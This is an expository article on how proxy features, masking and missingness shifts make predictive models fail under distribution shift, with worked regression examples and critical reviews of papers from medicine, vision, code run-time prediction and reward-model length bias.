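A link between severity and treatment can be absent from the training data and appear later. Randomized trials remove the link by assigning treatment by chance, so a predictor fitted to trial data on treatment alone learns the treatment's own effect. In ordinary practice, doctors may give the treatment mainly to the sickest patients. If it works well enough to offset their worse prospects, treated and untreated patients do about equally well, but the predictor predicts that treated patients will do much better. For example, if the harm from severity is $b=3$, the benefit of treatment is $c=-1$ and the doctors' response to severity is $a'=3$,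 the risk is 10 and the outcome variance is 2. The estimate of the treatment effect is still correct, but the prediction fails because treatment has become a sign of severity.

The full predictor gives zero weight to a proxy that has no effect of its own ($c=0$). A proxy-only predictor uses it as evidence about $X_1$, so a change in the link can harm that predictor. With $b=3$ and a source link of 3, the proxy's weight is 0.9. Reversing the link gives a risk of 34.3, compared with an outcome variance of 10. The proxy-only predictor does worse than guessing the mean whenever the link is below 0.15 or above 6.5. A stronger link makes the proxy a better guide to $X_1$, but the weight stays at 0.9, so the predictions become too extreme.

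### Proxies caused by the outcome

In medical diagnosis, the outcome often produces the feature. A disease changes a blood test or a heart tracing, and a model works backwards from the result to the disease. A simple version is

$$Y=X_1+\nu_Y,\qquad X_2=Y+\nu_2,$$

where $X_1$ and both noises have variance 1, so the outcome variance is 2. The least-squares weights are 0.5 and 0.5, with a source risk of 0.5.

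Masking $X_1$ raises the risk only to 0.75, compared with 0.67 if $X_2$ had its best weight when used alone, two thirds. Both features point in the same direction here, since $X_1$ predicts the outcome and $X_2$ is a noisy measurement of it. Without $X_1$, the predictor underuses $X_2$ and its predictions fall closer to the mean than they should. This holds for any effect sizes and noise levels as long as $X_1$ influences $X_2$ only through the outcome, so masking $X_1$ can never make such a predictor worse than guessing the mean.

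A change in how the outcome affects $X_2$ is more dangerous. Let $X_2=kY+\nu_2$ in the target, where $k$ was 1 in the source. The full predictor's risk becomes

$$\frac{(1-k)^2+(2-k)^2+1}{4}.$$

If the effect reverses ($k=-1$), the risk is 3.5, well above the variance of 2. The effect could reverse if a laboratory replaced a test on which high values indicate disease with one on which low values do, and kept the same field name. If the effect disappears ($k=0$), the risk is 1.5. The predictor does worse than the mean when $k$ is below −0.30 or above 3.30, so a change in the unit of measurement could also make it do worse.

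Including $X_1$ no longer protects the predictor, because the average outcome for a given pair of feature values now depends on $k$. Only a predictor that ignores $X_2$ is safe against every value of $k$. It gives $X_1$ a weight of 1 and has a risk of 1, twice the full predictor's source risk. As before, a predictor with the coefficients of the outcome's own equation is unaffected by changes in the equation for $X_2$. Those coefficients were 3 and 1 in the earlier example and are 1 and 0 here.

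Noisy measurements can hide the danger of such features. In one simulation, Oberst and colleagues used features that caused the outcome and features that resulted from it, with a separate hidden cause of shifts behind each group. The hidden cause behind the second group was harder to measure, so those features looked more stable than they were. The version of the method with one measurement gave them more weight than the version with two.

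Many diagnostic problems combine both arrangements, because a patient characteristic can affect both the disease and the test result. In *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare*, Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024) give the example of body mass index, which can cause an enlarged heart muscle and also affects the electrocardiogram that doctors use to detect it. They prove that if the characteristic causes the disease, changes in its distribution do not affect a model that includes it, but generally do affect a model that uses only the test result. In one simulation, a high test result indicated disease in one group of patients and health in the other, so the best prediction from the result alone depended on the proportion of patients in each group.

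If the characteristic and the disease are related only through a third factor, and that relationship changes, including the characteristic can make the model less robust. Blaas and colleagues found that, depending on the details, either the model with the characteristic or the one without it could then do better. They recommend working out which causal arrangement applies before choosing the features.

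The benefit was small on real data. Blaas and colleagues trained a neural network on a public collection of 21,837 ECG recordings and raised the share of test recordings from patients over 74 from 25% to as much as 90%. The rates of each diagnosis within an age group stayed roughly constant, which fits the case where age causes the disease. Adding age as an input improved accuracy slightly for some diagnoses and did not lower the AUC. Age could not be recovered precisely from the ECG alone, which explained only 64% of its variation. They suggest that disease may affect the ECG much more strongly than age affects disease.

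In all these tests the characteristic remained available. If it later goes missing, including it can do more damage than leaving it out. Suppose that $X_1$ also lowers the test result directly:

$$Y=X_1+\nu_Y,\qquad X_2=Y-3X_1+\nu_2.$$

The source weights are 2 and 0.5, and the source risk is again 0.5. Masking $X_1$ now gives a risk of 4.5, compared with a variance of 2, because the predictor can no longer use $X_1$ to cancel $X_1$'s direct effect on the test result.

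### Arrangements and shifts compared

The risks and variances in the table below come from the numerical examples, but the last column holds for any coefficients. Every feature has mean zero, and masked values are set to zero. "Full" means a predictor fitted on both features.

| Arrangement | Shift | Predictor | Target risk | Outcome variance | Can it do worse than the mean? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
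| Cause affects proxy, both affect outcome | Cause masked ($a=-3$) | Full | 10 | 2 | Yes, if the two routes oppose each other strongly enough |
| Same | Link from 3 to −3 | Full | 1 | 2 | No |
| Same | Link from 3 to −3 | Proxy-only | 34.3 | 2 | Yes |
| Same | Cause becomes constant ($a=1$) | Proxy-only | 3.25 | 2 | Yes |
| No link in the source | Cause masked | Full | 10 | 11 | No |
| No link in the source | Link from 0 to −3 | Proxy-only | 10 | 2 | Yes |
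| Proxy has no effect of its own | Cause masked | Full | 10 | 10 | No, it equals the mean |
| Proxy has no effect of its own | Link from 3 to −3 | Proxy-only | 34.3 | 10 | Yes |
| Outcome affects proxy | Cause masked | Full | 0.75 | 2 | No |
| Outcome affects proxy | Effect on proxy reverses | Full | 3.5 | 2 | Yes |
| Outcome and cause both affect proxy | Cause masked | Full | 4.5 | 2 | Yes |

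## Models with many features and neural networks

Exact least squares suits a model with two features and plenty of data. With hundreds of features, analysts usually add a penalty that keeps the weights small. A neural network often has more parameters than training cases, so many different parameter settings fit the data equally well. Both the penalty and the surplus parameters change how much a model relies on a proxy.

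### A penalty in the two-feature example

Ridge regression, which random masking of the training data imitates, minimizes the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights. Its solution is the least-squares formula with $\lambda$ added to each feature's variance. With $b=3$, $c=1$ and $a=-3$, and unlimited source data, the weights are

$$\beta(\lambda)=\begin{bmatrix}1+\lambda&-3\\-3&10+\lambda\end{bmatrix}^{-1}\begin{bmatrix}0\\1\end{bmatrix}=\frac{1}{1+11\lambda+\lambda^2}\begin{bmatrix}3\\1+\lambda\end{bmatrix}.$$

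A predictor with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ has a source risk of $2-2w_2+w_1^2-6w_1w_2+10w_2^2$. Masking $X_1$ removes the terms with $w_1$ and leaves $2-2w_2+10w_2^2$.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Weight on $X_1$ | Weight on $X_2$ | Source risk | Risk if $X_1$ is masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 2.70 | 0.91 | 1.01 | 8.46 |
| 0.1 | 1.42 | 0.52 | 1.25 | 3.68 |
| 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 1.69 | 2.00 |
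| 1 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 1.77 | 1.93 |
| 2.54 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1.86 | 1.90 |

A penalty of 0.1 removes more than three quarters of the excess risk after masking and adds 0.25 to the source risk. The penalty has this large an effect because the useful combination, $3X_1+X_2$, has a variance of only 1 despite its large weights. Ridge regression shrinks such combinations first because reducing their weights changes the predictions very little.

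The predictor does better than the mean after masking only if the penalty exceeds 0.61, and by then it has lost more than two thirds of its advantage in the source. Analysts would not normally choose such a large penalty, because they pick the one with the lowest error on held-out source data, and that penalty approaches zero here as the sample grows.

The effect of a penalty also depends on the features' units. If the analyst first rescales both features to a variance of 1, as is common, a penalty of 0.1 gives a source risk of 1.43 and a masked risk of 2.55.

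### Relying on a proxy that has no effect

A penalty can also make a predictor rely on a proxy that it would otherwise ignore. Let $b=3$, $a=3$ and $c=0$, so that the proxy has no effect of its own. Least squares gives it a weight of zero, but ridge regression gives it

$$w_2=\frac{9\lambda}{1+11\lambda+\lambda^2}.$$

This weight rises to 0.69 at $\lambda=1$ and then falls back towards zero. The proxy contains $3X_1$, so a weight of 1 on it contributes as much of $X_1$ as a weight of 3 on $X_1$ itself, and the smaller weight has a smaller penalty.

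In the last column of the next table, the proxy keeps its variance of 10 but no longer has any connection with $X_1$.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Weight on $X_1$ | Weight on $X_2$ | Source risk | $X_1$ masked | Proxy unconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.56 | 0.43 | 1.21 | 4.14 | 4.88 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 1.69 | 2.33 | 12.24 |
| Mean outcome | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

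The same reliance on the proxy helps a great deal if $X_1$ goes missing but does serious damage if the link breaks. With a penalty of 1, the predictor then does worse than guessing the mean, while the unpenalized predictor is unaffected.

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analyse this second danger for many features at once. Each input consists of a core feature $x$ and a spurious feature $y$, both lists of $d$ numbers. In a photograph of a boat, $x$ would be the boat and $y$ the blue background. The label $g$ depends only on $x$, plus noise, but $y$ is correlated with $x$. In the terms of the two-feature example, $x$ is the causal feature, $y$ is the proxy, and $c$ is zero.

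To measure how much a fitted model $f$ relies on the background, they replace the boat with an unrelated object $\tilde x$, keep the background, and check whether the model's output still varies with the original label:

$$\mathcal C=\operatorname{Cov}\big(f(\tilde x,y),\,g\big).$$

A model that does not use the background has $\mathcal C=0$. For a linear model with one proxy, $\mathcal C$ is the weight on the proxy times the proxy's covariance with the outcome. In the table above, a penalty of 1 gives $\mathcal C=0.69\times9\approx6.2$.

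With no penalty and more training cases than features, $\mathcal C$ averages exactly zero over the label noise. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, with a penalty $\lambda$, $\mathcal C$ stays close to the value it would have under ridge regression with unlimited data and a larger penalty $\tau$. The penalty $\tau$ is larger than $\lambda$ because the sample is limited. With twice as many cases as features, for example, $\tau$ is at most $2\lambda$. As in the two-feature calculation, $\mathcal C$ approaches zero when the penalty becomes very small or very large.

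For a given penalty, two properties of the spurious feature matter. The first is its conditional covariance given the core feature, which describes how much the background still varies among pictures of the same object:

$$S=\Sigma_{yy}-\Sigma_{yx}\Sigma_{xx}^{-1}\Sigma_{xy}.$$

Here $\Sigma_{yy}$ and $\Sigma_{xx}$ are the covariances within each part of the input, and the other two matrices are the covariances between the parts. In the two-feature example, $S$ is the variance of $\nu_2$. If $S$ is small, the core feature almost determines the background, and the penalized fit can substitute one for the other with little increase in error. The second property is the largest eigenvalue of $\Sigma_{yy}$, which is the variance of the background along its most variable direction. Bombari and Mondelli treat a large value as a sign of simplicity, because the pixels of a plain background vary together.

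They tested this with 10,000 images of boats and trucks from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. Before fitting, they altered the backgrounds to spread the variation more evenly over many directions. Models fitted to the altered images relied less on the background but had higher test error on images of the same kind.

Bombari and Mondelli's theory predicts this trade-off. They prove that if the core features are uncorrelated with equal variances, and there are enough training cases for the number of features, the penalty with the lowest source test error lies in a range where $\mathcal C$ is positive and still rising. Tuning the penalty in the usual way therefore leaves the model relying partly on the background. The population calculation above cannot show the penalty's benefit, because a penalty improves source predictions only when the sample is limited.

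In Zhou and colleagues' example, by contrast, the predictor correctly relies on the proxy, because the proxy does affect the outcome. More data or a smaller penalty would remove the reliance that Bombari and Mondelli study, but would bring Zhou and colleagues' predictor closer to the weights that fail after masking.

### More parameters than cases

A large network still relies on the confounded feature when the penalty is removed. Bombari and Mondelli trained a two-layer neural network on the boats and trucks and on coloured digits, and $\mathcal C$ stayed well above zero even with almost no penalty.

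They explain this with a random features model, a network whose first layer has fixed random weights, so that training adjusts only the output layer. If this network has many more parameters than training cases, its predictions approach those of ridge regression with the penalty

$$\tilde\lambda=\frac{2d}{n}\cdot\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{\mu_1^2}+\frac{2d}{\mu_1^2p}\lambda,$$

where $n$ is the number of cases and $p$ the number of parameters. The constants $\mu_1$ and $\tilde\mu$ measure the linear and non-linear parts of the function that each unit applies to its input. The first term remains when $\lambda$ is zero, so the network behaves as if it had a penalty that nobody chose. With 400 numbers in each part of the input and 2,000 cases, a common non-linear function gave an effective penalty of about 0.05 and clear reliance on the proxy. A nearly linear function gave about 0.005 and almost none.

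A random features model does not learn its own features, which limits how far the explanation applies to ordinary neural networks. Training an ordinary network also determines which patterns in an image or text reach the later layers, and "cause" and "proxy" may not correspond to separate inputs that someone could mask or remove.

Removing a spurious feature can increase the error even when the feature is a separate input. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, showed this with a single training case. The true outcome is $2z_1+2z_2$, and the spurious feature is $s=z_1+\alpha z_2$, which adds no information beyond $z_1$ and $z_2$. The training case has $z_1=1$, $z_2=0$, $s=1$ and an outcome of 2.

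Many sets of weights fit the training data in this case, and training finds the set with the smallest sum of squares. Without $s$, the weights on $z_1$ and $z_2$ are 2 and 0, with a sum of squares of 4. With $s$, the weights on $z_1$ and $s$ are both 1, with a sum of squares of 2. Because $s$ contains $\alpha z_2$, the second model effectively has a weight of $\alpha$ on $z_2$, although $z_2$ never varied in training. The true weight on $z_2$ is 2, so keeping $s$ reduces the error if $\alpha$ is between 0 and 4 and increases it outside that range.

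Khani and Liang found the same pattern in neural networks trained on 1,000 labelled images. One task was to recognize the left digit in pictures of two digits, which matched 90% of the time. Another was to tell whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature.

| Accuracy | With the spurious feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, all pictures | 92.7% | 92.1% |
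| Digits, pictures that don't match | 53.4% | 64.1% |
| Lipstick, all photographs | 83.5% | 82.5% |
| Lipstick, people wearing only earrings | 33.3% | 59.1% |

Removing the feature slightly lowered overall accuracy but greatly helped the people for whom it was misleading. In the digit task, the difference in overall accuracy shrank as the training set grew.

In a model with several spurious features, removing one can increase reliance on another. When Khani and Liang removed hair colour from a lipstick model that also used earrings, accuracy for people wearing only earrings fell from 37.0% to 33.3%.

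They partly avoided the trade-off by using unlabelled images. The model with the spurious feature labelled 50,000 of them, and a second model without the feature learned from those labels. The second model matched the first model's overall accuracy of 92.7% on the digit task and reached 83.2% on the lipstick task.

Later experiments on much larger models still show a trade-off. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), researchers fine-tuned two vision-language models, with 11 and 7 billion parameters, on examples where a spurious cue was misleading. As the share of these examples in the training data grew, both models improved on kinds of spurious cue they had not seen in training, but got worse on ordinary images.

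### Memorized errors

Large networks can also memorize wrong labels. Models that are more accurate in the source are usually more accurate in the target too, and Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, studied how memorizing wrong labels affects this pattern. They coloured handwritten digits so that colour predicted the label, changed some labels at random, and trained networks until the networks made no errors on the training set. The target had correct labels and a weaker connection between colour and label. Networks with higher source accuracy had higher target accuracy when there was little label noise, but lower target accuracy when there was a lot.

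To fit a mislabelled digit, a network has to use something that distinguishes it from correctly labelled digits of the same kind, such as features irrelevant to the task, which Sanyal and colleagues call nuisance features. Weights on these features may cause little error in the source, but their effects add up to a large error if a shift moves many of the features in an unfavourable direction. More data does not help if the share of wrong labels stays the same, because the number of wrong labels to memorize grows with the sample. In Sanyal and colleagues' linear simulations with label noise, larger training sets raised source accuracy but lowered target accuracy.

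They also fitted more than 400 models to satellite images in which region predicted the type of building or land use. Among models that fit noisy labels without training errors, those with higher source accuracy had lower target accuracy. The relationship remained positive when they stopped training early or used stronger penalties, so the failure depended on memorization. However, the noise was extreme, as they corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5.

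Later work found the inverse relationship without adding noise, but only in parts of the target data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from several hospital systems and tested them on X-rays from another. The correlation between source and target accuracy was 0.86 across all the target images, but −0.60 in a subset with 77% of them.

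An algorithm searched for a subset with the lowest possible correlation, so this result does not mean that a hospital would typically receive such a mix of patients. But the correlation was also negative for models that the search did not use, which makes a chance result unlikely. Such subsets varied widely in size. In a collection of photographs and drawings, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation contained only 6% of the target data.

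### When more source data raises the target error

Label noise is not necessary for more data to do harm. Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2024), in *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, consider ridge regression when the best weights change from $\beta$ in the source to $\tilde\beta$ in the target. Suppose first that all the features are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. With no data, ridge regression predicts zero for everyone, and its excess risk is $\|\tilde\beta\|^2$. With unlimited data it learns $\beta$ exactly, and its excess risk is $\|\beta-\tilde\beta\|^2$. The second is larger when

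$$\frac{\beta\cdot\tilde\beta}{\|\beta\|^2}<\frac12.$$

The left side is the many-feature counterpart of the ratio $s$ in the two-feature example, and the threshold of one half is the same.

Nguyen and colleagues show that the risk moves steadily between these two limits as the sample grows, if the analyst sets the penalty to minimize the source risk. Below one half, any amount of source data is therefore worse than none. Their formulas for the limits also cover masking, because they allow the features themselves to change. In the numerical case with $a=-3$, the excess risk is 0.1 with no data, the same as for guessing the mean, and 8.1 with unlimited data.

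If some features vary more than others, the error can fall and then rise as the training sample grows. A model learns the effects of highly variable features from few cases, but needs many more to learn the effects of features that hardly vary. If only the features that hardly vary change in the target, a moderate sample can be better than a large one. If the highly variable features change, the error can instead rise and then fall.

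The researchers tested the theory on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained one to predict the outcome for a new set of features from a list of numerical examples in its prompt, each with 32 features and an outcome. These examples served as the source data. When the new outcome followed sufficiently different weights from those in the examples, a longer list increased the error, in close agreement with the theory.

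They also fitted classifiers to images of digits and clothing and then shuffled the less variable image components between test images, which destroyed the connection between those components and the labels. When they shuffled most of the components, classifiers fitted to more data were less accurate.

### Predicting run times from code

Most experiments on spurious features use classification tasks, which have no outcome variance to compare the model's error with. *Shortcut to Nowhere* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies numerical outcomes. In one test, a language model reads a program and predicts its run time, with all times limited to between 0 and 1,000 milliseconds. The spurious feature is the programming language. The training data has 1,500 programs in each of 13 languages, and typical run times differ between languages.

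The researchers grouped the test programs by how often their combination of language and run time occurred in training. The ordinary model's average error was 268.7 milliseconds overall. It was 165.4 milliseconds for combinations with over 100 training examples and 529.8 milliseconds for those with fewer than 20.

Someone who guessed 500 for every program would never miss by more than 500, whereas the model's average miss on the rare combinations is 529.8. Guessing 500 also has a lower mean squared error, at most 250,000 compared with at least about 281,000 for the model. The model's $R^2$ on these combinations is therefore below −0.12.

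This test is demanding because the groups depend on the outcome. A program counts as rare because its run time is unusual for its language, so even a predictor that made the best possible use of the language would do badly on such programs. A deployed model would face the same difficulty only if these combinations of language and run time became common.

This test is a case of a changed link rather than masking, because the model is still given each program's language. Xu and colleagues reduced the error on rare combinations to 413.5 by giving them more weight in training and by sharing information between similar languages and nearby run times. The error on common combinations rose from 165.4 to 205.4.

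### Length and quality in reward models

Developers train language models partly with reward models, which score replies by how much people would like them. Better replies are often longer because they cover more, so length can act as a proxy for quality. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) separated length from quality by having a language model pad one reply to each of 100 questions with redundant phrases while keeping its content. Because rewriting can itself alter a reply, they compared the padded version with a second rewrite that removed the padding. They did the same for list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, and three people judged each pair.

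The reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, they disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, fewer than the 50% expected by chance, but for jargon and vagueness they disagreed on more than half. The presence of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

This setup resembles Bombari and Mondelli's in that the core feature remains available and the proxy changes independently of it. A model that assessed content perfectly would gain nothing from using length, just as the full two-feature predictor is unaffected when the link changes. The imbalance may partly come from the training data. When only one of two replies in that data contained a list, people chose the reply with the list 65.5% of the time, and Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models exaggerate such patterns.

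They then trained the models further on pairs in which the worse reply had the unwanted feature. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models almost didn't change. Disagreement over length fell by only 3.4 percentage points, and disagreement over flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4%.

Ordinary test data can hide this reliance. In the test set used in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025), people had preferred the longer reply in 58% of pairs, so a model that always chose the longer one would be right 58% of the time. Training a reward model to make its scores independent of length made it more accurate where people had preferred the shorter reply and less accurate where they had preferred the longer one. Overall accuracy fell slightly because the second group was larger.

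A preference for length sometimes reduces accuracy only slightly. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that all the reward models in one analysis favoured the longer option in a test of utilitarian judgements. A statistical adjustment to equal length changed their accuracy by at most 0.03.

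## Correcting the predictor for the target

If the source records are complete and the developers know that $X_1$ will be unavailable, they can refit the model on $X_2$ alone, as long as the link stays the same. In the numerical example with $b=3$, $c=1$ and $a=-3$, refitting lowers the target risk from 10 to 1.9.

Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020) study a related problem in *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding*. The historical data include every factor that influenced both a decision and its outcome, but some of them are unavailable or off limits at prediction time. The model must predict the outcome under a particular decision, such as whether a person would succeed on parole with minimal supervision. Refitting on the remaining features is not enough, because officials probably gave minimal supervision to people they considered low-risk.

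Similarly, if $X_2$ in the numerical case is a dose that doctors choose after looking at $X_1$, refitting gives the dose a weight of 0.1, but raising everyone's dose by one unit would raise the outcome by 1.

One approach to runtime confounding is to fit a model on all the features and use it to predict each past case's outcome under the decision of interest. A second model then learns to reproduce these predictions from the features that will be available at runtime. Coston and colleagues add a correction based on how officials made past decisions, which reduces the effect of errors in the first model.

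### When nobody knows the missingness rates

Refitting is harder if $X_1$ is missing only some of the time and no flag marks the gaps. The best weights depend on the missingness rates, which may be impossible to estimate from the data. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a yes/no feature reads 1 in 25% of records and 0 in the rest, with missing values recorded as 0. The true share of ones could be 25% with none missing, or 50% with half of them missing, and the records would look the same. An analyst would need extra information to tell these cases apart, such as a group of patients who are all known to have the feature.

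The analyst can still compare the rates in the two places. A recorded value other than zero is always genuine. If a share $q$ of the true values are non-zero, then a share $(1-m)q$ of the recorded values are. The true share $q$ is the same in source and target, so dividing one recorded share by the other removes it:

$$\kappa=\frac{P^t(\tilde X\neq 0)}{P^s(\tilde X\neq 0)}=\frac{(1-m^t)\,q}{(1-m^s)\,q}=\frac{1-m^t}{1-m^s}.$$

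This visibility ratio is below 1 if the feature is missing more often in the target than in the source, and above 1 if it is missing less often. Zhou and colleagues mostly work with $r=1-\kappa$, which they call the relative missingness rate. They prove that the features' ratios are enough to convert the source distribution into the target distribution, provided that every feature is sometimes visible in the source.

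In the made-up hospital with the new vaccination question, the share of patients with a recorded "yes" rose from 40% to 72%, so $\kappa$ is 1.8. Before the question was added, 0.8% of all patients had a recorded "yes" and later needed admission, while 2.8% had a recorded "no" and later did. Multiplying the first figure by 1.8 gives 1.44%. Total admissions stay at 3.6% of all patients, which leaves 2.16% for those with a "no". These patients now make up 28% of the total, so their admission rate is 7.7%.

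That is the correct new rate, and the hospital found it without admissions data from the new period or knowing that 80% of its patients had had a vaccine. The answer would be the same if the true share were 90% and the missingness rate had fallen from 56% to 20%. The answer would be wrong if part of the rise came from new vaccinations.

With several features, Zhou and colleagues' proof starts from the records that contain no zeros. Masking only makes these records rarer, so an analyst can calculate how many there would be at a different missingness rate. Records with one zero are a mixture of those whose zero is genuine and those from the first group that have lost a value. The analyst now knows the size of the first group, so they can work out how many records are of each kind, then do the same for records with two zeros, and so on.

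### Masking the source further

Zhou and colleagues turn this result into two algorithms. The first works with any type of model but requires that no feature goes missing less often in the target than in the source. The analyst estimates $\kappa$ for each feature, keeps each source value with probability $\kappa$, sets the others to zero, and fits a model to the altered data. A value then remains visible with probability

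$$(1-m^s)\,\kappa=1-m^t,$$

which is the same as in the target. If the missingness rate is 50% in the source and 70% in the target, for example, $\kappa$ is 0.6 and the analyst masks another 40% of the surviving values.

If $X_1$ is complete in the source and always missing in the target, $\kappa$ is zero and the procedure amounts to refitting without $X_1$. The procedure avoids the trade-off of masking training data as a general precaution, because its masking rate matches the target.

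The procedure cannot help the hospital that adds a vaccination question, because an analyst cannot restore values that nobody recorded. If the hospital later dropped the question, it could mask 44% of the recorded "yes" entries and refit the predictor.

The estimate of $\kappa$ also has sampling error, which Zhou and colleagues bound. With 10,000 records from each period, the hospital's estimate of 1.8 would be within about 0.10 of the true value with 95% probability. For a rare feature that is non-zero in 1% of records, the bound is about 3, which is too wide to be useful for a ratio near 1. The typical error for such a feature would be closer to 0.14, but this is still large enough to distort the masking.

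### Adjusting linear weights

The second algorithm works whether features go missing more or less often in the target, but only for linear models. Its formula is

$$\beta^t=E\big[\tilde X^t\tilde X^{t\top}\big]^{-1}\Big(\kappa\odot E\big[\tilde X^sY\big]\Big).$$

This is the usual least-squares formula, with its two terms estimated from different data. The matrix describes how the recorded features vary together, and an analyst can measure it in the target without knowing any outcomes. The average product of each feature with the outcome has to come from the source. Random masking multiplies this average by $1-m$, so multiplying the source value by $\kappa$ gives the target value.

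Zhou and colleagues' Proposition 2 has $r$ where this formula has $\kappa$. That must be a misprint, because the derivation in their appendix gives the factor $(1-m^t)/(1-m^s)$. If source and target were identical, $r$ would be zero for every feature, so the printed formula would set all the weights to zero.

Suppose half of the $X_1$ values are missing in the source and none in the target. In the numerical case, the source weights are 0.545 and 0.182, and their risk on complete records is 1.67. With $\kappa=2$ for $X_1$, the formula gives weights of 3 and 1 and a risk of 1. The analyst has recovered the weights for complete data from incomplete records, without target outcomes or flags.

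An analyst can also calculate the matrix from source data. They multiply each diagonal entry, which is the average square of one feature, by that feature's $\kappa$. They multiply each off-diagonal entry, which involves two features, by the $\kappa$ of both, because both values have to be visible. Zhou and colleagues combine this estimate with the one from the target, weighting each by its sample size.

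For non-linear models, the proof shows that a correction exists even when some features go missing less often in the target, but Zhou and colleagues leave a practical method for this case to future work.

### Tests with artificial masking

In the 0/1 version of Confounded Features, the adjustment lowered the linear model's error from 1.10 to 0.21 times the outcome variance, almost exactly the error of a linear model fitted to target outcomes. Adjusting the linear model reduced error more than replacing it with unadjusted XGBoost (0.48) or an unadjusted neural network (0.32).

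In the setting behind these figures, 90% of source records lack $X_1$ and 10% lack $X_2$, and the target reverses these rates. The target therefore mostly hides the proxy, $X_2$, so these figures don't show what happens when the cause is mostly hidden. Zhou and colleagues also plot the error of linear models across a range of settings, including ones where the target mostly hides the cause, $X_1$. The source predictor's error rises steeply towards both ends of the range, while the adjusted model's error falls.

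The figures also do not fit the equations that Zhou and colleagues give for the simulation:

$$X_2=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(2X_1+u)}},\qquad Y=X_1-X_2+u_Y,$$

where $X_1$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and both noises have variance 1. The outcome variance is then about 1.14, so no predictor could have an error below 0.88 times the variance. A linear source predictor with a constant would score about 0.94 and the best linear predictor about 0.92, which leaves almost nothing to correct. Smaller outcome noise does not fully explain the discrepancy. Even without any, the masking would keep every predictor above about 0.32, but the reported best is 0.20. The simulated proxy was probably less noisy too. The comparison between methods may still be sound, but the size of the improvement belongs to data that the paper does not describe accurately.

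Zhou and colleagues then used real features from three public datasets, on income, bank marketing and thyroid disease. They generated the outcomes themselves, as weighted sums of the features, and masked values at random with rates of up to 90% that differed between source and target. These are the average errors of the linear models as a share of the outcome variance:

| Dataset | Records | Unadjusted | Adjusted | Fitted on target outcomes |
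|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 48,842 | 0.422 | 0.407 | 0.405 |
| Bank marketing | 48,188 | 0.518 | 0.469 | 0.465 |
| Thyroid disease | 2,800 | 0.509 | 0.493 | 0.356 |

The adjustment removed about nine tenths of the avoidable error in the two large datasets but only a tenth in the small one, probably because of estimation error in the small sample. The appendix has different figures for thyroid disease, which put the share removed at about 40%.

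When every feature had more missing values in the target, extra masking of the source did slightly better than the linear adjustment and also worked for other models. It lowered the neural network's error on the thyroid data from 0.371 to 0.322, close to the 0.312 of a network fitted on target outcomes. In the appendix's tests where some features were missing less often in the target, extra masking made XGBoost slightly worse than no adjustment in all three datasets.

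In these three datasets, no unadjusted model did worse on average than guessing the mean. Zhou and colleagues drew every outcome weight from the range 0 to 10, so no feature had a negative direct effect, and two routes to the outcome could oppose each other only where the features were negatively correlated. These experiments therefore test the correction but hardly test the kind of failure Confounded Features describes.

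### Two real hospitals

The last experiment used real outcomes and naturally occurring gaps. Zhou and colleagues took records from two hospitals in eICU, a database of intensive-care patients, and predicted whether each patient would die within 48 hours. One hospital had 3,006 patients, of whom 9.7% died, and the other had 2,663, of whom 10.0% died. The last row of this table is calculated from those death rates:

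| Mean squared error | Tested at hospital 1 | Tested at hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted at the other hospital | 0.152 | 0.122 |
| Fitted at the other hospital, then adjusted | 0.457 | 0.378 |
| Fitted at the other hospital, with imputation | 0.089 | 0.090 |
| Fitted at the same hospital | 0.056 | 0.060 |
| Mean outcome | 0.088 | 0.090 |

The unadjusted models did worse than guessing the mean, with errors 1.7 and 1.4 times the outcome variance. The adjustment roughly tripled those errors.

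Zhou and colleagues conclude that imputation performed best of the transferred models, but the imputed models seem to have given every patient the same prediction. Their AUC was exactly 0.500 at both hospitals. Their areas under the precision-recall curve were 0.548 and 0.550, and a constant prediction can get exactly these scores, which equal half the sum of one and the death rate. The imputation treated every zero as missing, and most of the features were yes/no fields. Removing the zeros from such a field leaves only ones, so the imputation can only fill the gaps with more ones, which makes the feature useless.

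The adjustment probably failed because the hospitals differed in more than their record-keeping. Patients in a neurological unit made up 19% of the first hospital's records and 32% of the second's, and African American patients made up 14% and 7%. The patients themselves presumably differed, but the formula treats these differences as missingness. Using it amounts to assuming that the second hospital failed to record the ethnicity of half of its African American patients. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they had no particular reason to expect missingness shift to matter more here than differences in the patients or their diseases. They also expected the gaps in the records to depend on patients' condition, which violates the assumption of random masking.

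The two-feature example shows how such a mistake can harm a predictor that needs no correction. Suppose that both places have complete records and the link changes from −3 to 0. The full predictor still has a risk of 1, because it contains the correct direct weights. The adjustment finds no change in missingness, so $\kappa=1$, but it combines the target's feature matrix with the source's average products:

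$$\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix}^{-1}\begin{bmatrix}0\\1\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}0\\1\end{bmatrix}.$$

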